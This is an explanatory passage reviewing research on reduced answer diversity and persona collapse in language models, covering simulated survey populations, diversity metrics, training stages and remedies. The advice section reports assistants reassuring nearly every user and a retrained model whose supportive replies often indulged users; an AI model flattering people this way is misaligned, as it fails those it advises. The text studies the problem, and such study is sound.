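Asking for probabilities may not be why verbalized sampling helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tests simple questions and compares verbalized sampling with a prompt that just asks for all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, it covered 89.8% of the possible answers with the plain prompt. Adding a request for probabilities lowered this to 84.3%, and the original verbalized sampling prompt reached only 68.6%. For a small Llama model, adding the request raised coverage slightly, from 88.6% to 89.8%. In creative writing, Zhang, Yu and colleagues did find that verbalized sampling had an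 advantage over asking for a list, so the benefit may depend on the task.

Other changes to the prompt also have some effect. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in five new ways, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. However, the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled.

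These results matter for deciding who should fix the problem. The version of *Artificial Hivemind* that Schaeffer and colleagues quote concludes that more general solutions are needed in training, partly because most answers stayed similar under min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one method's failure is weak evidence about others, and that the original human evaluations of min-p show no gain in diversity. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* more cautiously describes training as one part of a broader solution. A good prompt can bring out answers that a model rarely gives, but most users won't write one, so a model's default answers still matter unless developers build such prompts into their products.

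### Following one model through training

The most informative evidence about causes comes from the open model Olmo 3, because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the base model's variety of meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Version | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
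|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 points | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | Only stage | 93% |

The Think version imitated worked-out answers from just two other models and lost most of its variety at once. The Instruct version started from the Think version's first stage, then imitated answers from a wider range of sources and regained some of the lost variety. The data a model imitates therefore appears to strongly affect its variety, although the two versions differ in other ways too.

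Typicality bias among human raters can't directly explain the Think version's early loss, which came before any preference training. It could have contributed indirectly if the two models that supplied the answers had already learned the bias from their own raters. The Instruct version's loss during preference training fits the theory better, but GPT models made some of the preference judgments, so human taste may not be the cause.

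In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues propose another cause, which is the template of markers separating the user's messages from the assistant's. They found that these markers considerably restrict what a model writes, even at a high temperature. Karouzos and colleagues tested a different feature of the format by making the Think version answer without writing out its reasoning first. This lowered its accuracy on many tasks but didn't restore the lost variety.

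Lake and colleagues' explanation holds for some tasks. On the programming test HumanEval, removing wrong answers accounted for more than 90% of the lost variety, but on the instruction-following test, most of the loss was among correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that both sides of the dispute are partly right, to a degree that depends on the task.

The models that kept the variety performed worse. In story writing, the Think and Instruct versions beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, while RL-Zero won about half. On a school mathematics test, RL-Zero models answered 50 to 61% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. The study therefore doesn't show that developers can keep 93% of the variety and still produce a good assistant.

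For contested questions, the dispute remains open. The Think version lost 78% of its variety on questions from PRISM, but the measure compares whole answers, so it doesn't show whether the loss is harmless, with every answer presenting the same five views, or serious, with every answer presenting the same single view. OvertonBench can be used to distinguish these cases because people with different views rate each answer, but its researchers tested only finished assistants. Running the same test on a base model and on each later stage of its training would show which views disappear and when. Repeating it with several companies' base models would show whether they were already alike before post-training.

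## Persona collapse: when many assigned characters answer alike

Researchers who simulate a population often give the model a different character for each run, such as a retired teacher in Lagos or a young accountant in Lyon. Persona collapse occurs when the simulated population is less varied than a real one. Each character can look convincing by itself, so researchers can detect the collapse only by comparing the whole simulated population with real people.

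Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, built 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, including age, occupation, religion, medical history and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They removed impossible combinations, such as a five-year-old accountant, but kept unusual ones. Eight models then played every persona in a 44-item personality questionnaire, 131 moral dilemmas and a self-introduction. The researchers compared the personas' questionnaire answers with those of the 2,058 Americans in Twin-2K-500.

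### Three measures of a simulated crowd

If people stood in a field, closer together the more similar their answers were, the Americans would form a loose crowd filling much of it. A simulated crowd can differ from them by leaving parts of the field empty, by bunching into groups, or by varying in fewer ways.

**Coverage** works much as it did in Yang and colleagues' study of uses for a rope, except that the radius differs from person to person. Draw a circle around each person, just large enough to include their *k* nearest human neighbors. Coverage is the share of circles that contain at least one simulated character. If *H* is the set of people, *M* the set of characters, *d* the distance between two sets of answers and *r*ₖ(*h*) the radius of person *h*'s circle, then

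$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \mathbf{1}\left[\min_{m \in M} d(h,m) \le r_k(h)\right]$$

**Uniformity** measures how evenly the characters spread out. Pick random spots in the field and measure the distance *u* from each one to the nearest character. Then pick random characters and measure the distance *w* from each one to its nearest neighbor. The Hopkins statistic compares the two:

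$$\text{Hopkins} = \frac{\sum_i u_i}{\sum_i u_i + \sum_i w_i}$$

If the characters stand in tight groups with empty grass between them, *u* is large and *w* is small. If they average 3 meters and 1 meter, for example, the statistic is 0.75. A random scatter gives about 0.5, and a regular grid gives less.

**Complexity** measures in how many independent directions the answers vary. If the characters stand in a line, doubling the distance you search roughly doubles the number of neighbors you find. In an open field it quadruples the number, and in a crowded building with many floors it multiplies it by eight. These crowds have dimensions of 1, 2 and 3. A standard estimate of the dimension around a character *x* is

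$$D(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln\frac{r_k(x)}{r_j(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

where *r*ⱼ(*x*) is the distance from *x* to its *j*th nearest neighbor. The questionnaire has 44 items, so the real "field" has 44 dimensions. A line of characters that winds all over it could have high coverage and still have a complexity close to 1.

### Wide but simple, or complex but unlike people

Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, reached a coverage of 0.80. Xiao and colleagues' project page for an earlier version of the study lists the model's complexity as 7.3, compared with 14.4 for people. Its characters therefore appear in most parts of the field but vary in about half as many independent ways as people do.

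MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, has the opposite problem. The project page gives it a complexity of 22.3, well above the human figure, but its coverage was only 0.06. High complexity doesn't necessarily mean rich characters. Answering all 44 items at random also produces variation in many independent directions, but the answers rarely resemble a real person's, because people who call themselves talkative usually call themselves outgoing too. The model's other results fit random answering. It barely followed the personality traits it was told to have, and in the self-introductions its intraclass correlation was only 0.17, so most of the variation came from chance rather than the persona.

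Coverage scores need a human benchmark. The project page puts human coverage at 1.0, but that is true by definition, since each person falls inside their own circle. A new sample of people would miss some circles. If each circle reached to the fifth-nearest neighbor, a random sample of 1,144 other Americans would cover about 89% of them. On that assumption, Qwen3-4B's 80% would fall modestly short of the human benchmark, and MiniMax-M2-Her's 6% would still fall far short.

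A model can also collapse in one task but not another. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained to play established characters, chose the midpoint of the scale for 83.7% of its questionnaire answers but gave the most varied answers of any model on the moral dilemmas. The least varied model on the dilemmas effectively used only 1.2 of the scale's five points and gave the same answer for every persona on 17 of the 131 dilemmas.

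A persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in verdicts on the dilemmas. But people's verdicts on personal conflicts may not depend much on their politics either, and there is no human comparison for the dilemmas. The prompt also told each persona to judge as an impartial observer, which may have encouraged the models to set the character aside.

In the self-introductions, the models mentioned a persona's gender 89% of the time and its country 86% of the time, but its age only 30% and its social class only 23%. Xiao and colleagues warn that a simulated society could look mixed by gender and nationality while revealing almost nothing about class. The ranking is plausible, but the figure for gender is doubtful. The researchers searched for keywords such as "he" followed by a space. Unless their software also checked where the word began, it would have counted every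 "the" as a mention of a man. They also had no human introductions to show how often people state their own class.

### Do faithful models exaggerate traits?

To measure fidelity, Xiao and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the traits they assigned and the traits the personas displayed in the questionnaire. They also measured how far apart the high and low scorers were, using Cohen's *d*:

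$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{high}} - \bar{x}_{\text{low}}}{s}$$

Here the numerator is the difference between the two groups' average scores, and *s* is the standard deviation within the groups. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had an average *d* above 6. Qwen3-32B, with a fidelity of 0.94, averaged 13.7. The researchers conclude that the most faithful models exaggerate traits far beyond human levels.

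By the usual rules of thumb, a *d* of 2 is already huge. But those rules are for ordinary groups, such as patients who did or didn't take a drug, and the people in such groups overlap. High and low scorers on a trait are far apart by definition. If people's scores follow a normal curve, the separation depends on how extreme someone must be to count as high or low:

| Who counts as high and low | Separation (*d*) |
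|---|---|
| The top and bottom third | 4.1 |
| The top and bottom fifth | 6.0 |
| The top and bottom tenth | 8.5 |
| The top and bottom 2.5% | 13.7 |

A separation of 6 is therefore not in itself a caricature, because "high extraversion" could reasonably describe the most extraverted fifth of people. Qwen3-32B's separation of 13.7 is harder to defend, because it implies that "high" means the most extreme person in 40. If a third of the personas have that label, the population will contain far too many extreme characters. Measurement error in real questionnaires also brings the groups closer together. If error made up a fifth of the variation in people's scores, the separation between the top and bottom thirds would be about 3.0.

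A large *d* can come from a wide gap between the groups or from little variety within them. On a five-point scale, two averages can't be more than four points apart, so a *d* of 13.7 requires a standard deviation of at most 0.29 points within the groups. Qwen3-32B's highly extraverted characters must therefore be very alike, whether or not they are also too extraverted.

The calculation also gives reason to doubt that higher fidelity requires less realism. Dividing a normal population into thirds gives a fidelity of 0.94, the same as Qwen3-32B's, with less than a third of the model's separation. A better test would use personas based on real people's scores and check whether the model reproduces both the gap between the groups and the variety within them.

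### More personas and more training

Xiao and colleagues drew samples of 50 to 1,100 personas, five times for each size, and found that the collapse persisted in larger populations. This suggests that small samples don't explain it. The extra characters mostly gave answers within the range the model already covered.

The researchers also followed two models through further training for role-play:

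| Model | Coverage | Complexity | Separation (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| After persona fine-tuning (CoSER-Llama-8B) | 0.16 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| After persona fine-tuning (CoSER-Qwen-32B) | 0.56 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| After reinforcement learning as well (HER-32B) | 0.38 | 6.8 | 11.0 |

Persona fine-tuning narrowed both populations and brought the high and low scorers closer together. In Llama's case, this was partly because the model became less faithful: its fidelity fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Llama's characters also became more clustered, with the Hopkins statistic rising from 0.69 to 0.91. Reinforcement learning then made the Qwen population more complex but moved it further from people. Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering made almost no difference, and coverage was 0.64 either way.

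These results don't rule out that training could help. Playing a character from a story is a different task from answering a questionnaire as an ordinary citizen, and neither kind of training rewarded the model for producing a realistic population. A model that chooses the midpoint five times out of six may have just become worse at answering questionnaires.

Xiao and colleagues argue that their American reference makes the estimate of collapse conservative, because the world's population would be harder to cover. But the reference could also make the estimate too high. Their personas include Nigerians and Indians, and a model that played them accurately might place them away from the Americans and so score lower on coverage. The study also leaves out general-purpose proprietary models, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.

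Digital twins built with Twin-2K-500, each of which imitates a real person, provide some evidence on proprietary models. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, mainly using GPT-4.1. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the same model with no persona (a distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the person it represented (0.252). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also tested, but GPT-4.1 gave the best results overall. All of these models are now old, but the problem hasn't disappeared. The more recent GPT-6-sol put nearly all of its simulated Koreans on the same side of a question about work and family.

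### Beliefs that fit together too neatly

A simulated population can match the public on every question and still get the combinations of answers wrong. Real people often hold unexpected combinations of views, such as wanting both lower taxes and more immigration. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions.

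They measured constraint, which is how strongly a person's answer to one question predicts the answers to others. One measure is the share of all variation that lies along a single dimension:

$$\text{Share} = \frac{\lambda_1}{p}$$

Here *p* is the number of questions and *λ*₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations between them. If three questions correlate with one another at 0.2, one dimension accounts for 47% of the variation. If they correlate at 0.8, it accounts for 87%, and you could guess most of a person's opinions from any one of them.

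The models' personas had substantially higher constraint than people. Their answers overemphasized the main dimension of opinion and lacked some of the secondary patterns in the human answers. Controlling for demographic traits reduced constraint far more for the personas than for people, which means that demographics explain much more of the connection between opinions in the models' answers than in people's.

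Some of the gap may come from random errors in the human answers, which weaken the correlations between them. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35 if 30% of the variation in each answer were random error. Barrie and Cerina account for sampling error in the survey, but that doesn't remove respondents' mistakes. Retesting the same people would show how much of the complexity in the human answers is real.

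### National differences that shrink or grow

Models can also make countries too similar or too different. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, call these errors flattening and caricature. For each question, they average the answer shares of all the countries and measure how far each country is from that average:

$$V = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} JS(s_{ik}, m_i)^2, \qquad CDP = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{people}}}$$

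There are *n* questions and *K* countries. For each question, *s* is one country's answer shares and *m* is the average of those shares across all countries. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance, *JS*. A CDP below 100% indicates flattening, and one above 100% indicates caricature.

Suppose 70% of people in one country agree with a statement and 30% in another do. If a model predicts 60% and 40%, it has halved the difference, but the CDP is only 24%. The measure changes roughly with the square of the difference, so its square root better reflects the size of the error.

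Chae and colleagues tested four open models on six questions from the World Values Survey in six countries, and on a personality test in three. They simulated 300 respondents per country with each of three kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt gives | CDP | Rough size of national differences |
|---|---|---|
| Only the country | 184–501% | 1.4 to 2.2 times the real size |
| A one-line persona expanded into a profile | 44–99% | 0.7 to 1.0 times |
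| Many attributes from a fixed list | 14–59% | 0.4 to 0.8 times |

The models exaggerated what was distinctive about a country when the prompt named only the country, but made countries too alike when it included many personal attributes. The detailed prompts still gave the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real answers in six of the eight combinations of model and survey. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would therefore have chosen the method that reduced national differences most.

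This is possible because the countries differ much less from one another than the models differ from people. Replacing every country's real answers with the international average would produce only 9.3% of the typical model's error on the values questions and 2.3% on the personality test. Losing all national differences would therefore barely change an average accuracy score.

The detailed prompts may have caused some of the flattening, because the researchers drew the attributes from the same list for every country. If simulated Kenyans and Germans have the same mix of lifestyles and beliefs, their answers will tend to be similar. CDP also doesn't measure the direction of differences, so the score wouldn't change if a model swapped the answers of two countries.

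### When more detail makes a persona worse

Adding detail to persona descriptions can make a model's characters less distinct. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, tested the effect of longer descriptions by starting with age and gender and adding attributes such as education, decision style and background. For each persona, they averaged the model's internal activations while it answered a fixed set of questions. The average distance between personas in one 72-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 14.38 to 5.90 as the descriptions grew more detailed.

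The researchers then had personas predict whether companies' social media posts would get high or low engagement. Personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for detailed customer profiles written by a model and 50.7% for profiles defined by experts. Longer versions of the same descriptions didn't consistently do better or worse, so length alone doesn't explain the differences in accuracy.

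The profiles differed in more than their level of detail, though. The richer ones described each brand's ideal customers, while the simple ones covered a broader public that may have been closer to the posts' real audience. Predicting the total response to a post is also different from reproducing how individuals disagree.

A more direct comparison with survey answers gave a similar result. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on more than 70,000 answers by Americans to the World Values Survey. Personas with several attributes did not clearly improve predictions overall and often made them significantly worse. Predictions changed little for most questions, and most of the decline in accuracy occurred on a few questions and among underrepresented groups.

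More information about a person can still help a model tell people apart. In the study of digital twins, the correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was 0.20 when the model had that person's answers to more than 500 questions, 0.15 with demographics alone, and 0.08 with no persona. But average accuracy barely changed (0.748, 0.746 and 0.734). If two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4, a model that predicts 3 and 5 puts them in the right order, but each prediction is off by 1, just as it would be if the model predicted 3 for both.

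### Possible causes

Some loss of variety would occur even if the model understood people perfectly. The variation in people's answers *Y* has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(E[Y|X]) + E[\text{Var}(Y|X)]$$

The variance in people's answers has two parts: differences between the average answers for each description, and differences among people who fit the same description. If the descriptions explain 20% of the variance and the model always gives the average answer for each one, the standard deviation of the simulated answers will be √0.2, or about 45%, of the human one. Giving the best guess for each person therefore produces a population that is too uniform. To restore the variety, the model would have to draw answers at random in realistic proportions, or invent further details about each character that affect the answers.

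Raising the temperature doesn't reliably make personas' answers more varied. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, built personas from 2,414 real respondents to the World Values Survey in Turkey. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was about half that of the human answers at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3.

Post-training probably contributes too. In experiments by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, adding detail reduced the distance between personas by about 59% in the post-trained Qwen model and 35% in its base version. In a large Llama model, the distance fell by 55% in the post-trained version and 29% in the base version. Base models also collapse, but less. Xiao and colleagues tested only post-trained models because base models can't reliably follow an instruction to play a persona.

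Post-training adds a default character, the helpful assistant, which may remain present when the model plays somebody else. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, averaged its internal activations for each role, and searched for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones, and the model's default character was close to one end.

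Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between a model's average activations as the default assistant and its average activations across all the roles. They could steer a model by adding a multiple of this difference to its activations. Without steering, a Qwen model playing an economist still named Alibaba as its developer. When steered away from the assistant, it described being born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced a mystical or theatrical style, so moving a model away from the assistant doesn't necessarily make it respond more like an ordinary person.

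This suggests how collapse could arise. If every persona blends the assigned character with the same assistant, the personas will resemble one another. Only 4 to 19 dimensions also accounted for 70% of the variation between the roles. But Lu and colleagues didn't measure how varied a simulated population was, and their roles were archetypes rather than survey respondents. Some form of the axis also exists before post-training, since in base models it already promotes helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches. Measuring coverage at several steering strengths would test the explanation directly.

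Keeping activations within the assistant's normal range along the axis cut harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. If this restriction also makes personas more alike, developers may need separate models for assistance and for simulation.

### Two ways to restore variety

One remedy is to ask the model for the whole population's distribution of answers in a single request, as in verbalized sampling, instead of asking each character separately. Özkan did this, then used software to assign answers to characters according to their profiles. Across three models, asking for the distribution raised the match with the survey by 7 to 10 points out of 100. It also made the answers too varied, as the standard deviation rose from about half the human figure to between 1.26 and 1.37 times it. A statistical adjustment reduced this to 1.11 times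 the human figure and improved the match by a further 2 points.

Another remedy is to choose more varied characters. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) develops programs that create a population for any setting, such as the customers of food delivery apps in London. A program starts with ways those people might differ, such as budget and diet, and spreads positions over the whole range of each. A language model then turns every position into a short description, and the description into a full character.

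The researchers improved the programs over 500 rounds with AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the versions that score best. Each candidate program created groups of 25 personas, which answered questionnaires, and each group received scores on six measures of diversity. Many of the best programs dropped the childhood memories that an earlier method had used to explain a character, and instead described the character's beliefs and everyday rules for making decisions.

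Paglieri and colleagues then compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 people who had taken a Big Five questionnaire that played no part in the training:

| Source of the personas | Coverage of human answers | Personas within the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved Persona Generator | 62.9% | 98% |
| Generator written by Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.1% | 100% |
| Nemotron Personas, based on US demographics | 51.5% | 100% |
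| Earlier generator using childhood memories | 44.0% | 100% |
| Only a name | 28.1% | 100% |

The evolved program covered more of the human answers than the other sets of characters did, and almost none of its characters fell outside the human range. A sample of other people covered 91.1% of the answers, considerably more than the program did. The characters given only a name all stayed within the human range but missed most of it.

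Coverage is a better goal for finding unusual reactions than for estimating how common they are. If a program spreads its characters evenly from the most introverted to the most extraverted, it creates too many characters at both ends. Paglieri and colleagues point out that researchers can resample the characters to match any target population. In a simulated poll, though, the target is often the unknown distribution of opinion that the researcher wants to measure.

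### Advice that always takes the same approach

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) use "persona collapse" for a different problem in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. They are concerned with an assistant that has no assigned character and takes the same approach with everyone, comforting people who would be better served by a challenge or practical instructions.

The researchers compared human and model replies to 1,280 requests for advice on Reddit, using a model as a judge to classify the replies into five approaches. The judge classified 46% of the human replies as reassurance that respected the person's ability to decide, compared with 91 to 99.8% of those by GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The human replies were as varied as if they had been split evenly among 3.87 approaches, compared with 1.01 to 1.45 for the models.

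Variety alone didn't improve the advice. When Kumar and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the human replies, its replies became as varied as people's, but the supportive ones often indulged the user and the challenging ones were often cynical. Raters ranked them above the original model's replies only about a quarter of the time. The most successful method used human replies to guide the model's approach, let the model choose the wording, and then rewarded it for the quality of its advice. Raters expected that model's replies to help more in the long term than the original's, but they also saw more potential harm in them.

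### What simulated polls and user tests can miss

Collapse can make a simulated poll greatly overstate the leading party's support. Özkan gave a model the values and demographics of Turkish respondents, left out their party preference, and had each simulated voter choose a party. The largest party had won 42.6% of the real vote, but 88.0% of the simulated voters chose it. The survey lacked much of the information that decides a vote, such as how people feel about the candidates. If the same party is the most likely choice for nearly every profile, a model that always picks the most likely choice will give that party nearly every vote.

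Adding simulated voters would make the wrong estimate look more precise. With 10,000 of them, the usual margin of error for the 88% would be less than one percentage point, even though the figure is off by 45 points. When Özkan asked the model for the whole distribution instead, the total variation distance from the official result was only 0.051. But the model had probably learned the result, because the election took place before its training ended.

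Collapse can also distort the comparisons that people run polls to make. A simulated survey could get the national average right but still understate a generation gap, exaggerate the divide between parties or miss voters with unusual combinations of views. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes an experiment with 996 Americans in which researchers gave some simulated respondents transcripts of interviews with the real ones. The researchers concluded that simulated surveys are suitable for exploring ideas but not for measuring opinion. Prolific, the company behind the study, provides human survey participants, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

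Companies that test products on simulated users may miss the people who would run into trouble. The digital twins showed nearly perfect knowledge where real people made mistakes, so they could get through a form that would confuse a customer. They were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. In another of Özkan's experiments, simulated travelers chose the cheapest flight 80% of the time. Wealthier characters paid for comfort more often, but only 32% of the time, so an airline relying on these simulations could underestimate demand for better seats.

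More varied personas can reveal some of these problems. Paglieri and colleagues asked simulated customers to react to an imaginary meal delivery service. Characters from the evolved generator found 76.9% of the problems on a combined list, compared with 61.7% for the earlier method that used childhood memories and 15.7% for characters with only a name. They pointed out, for example, that flatmates who share a fridge may have no room for a week of meals, and that some older people need to order by landline. However, the list came from the simulated customers' complaints, so the percentages don't account for problems that none of them noticed.
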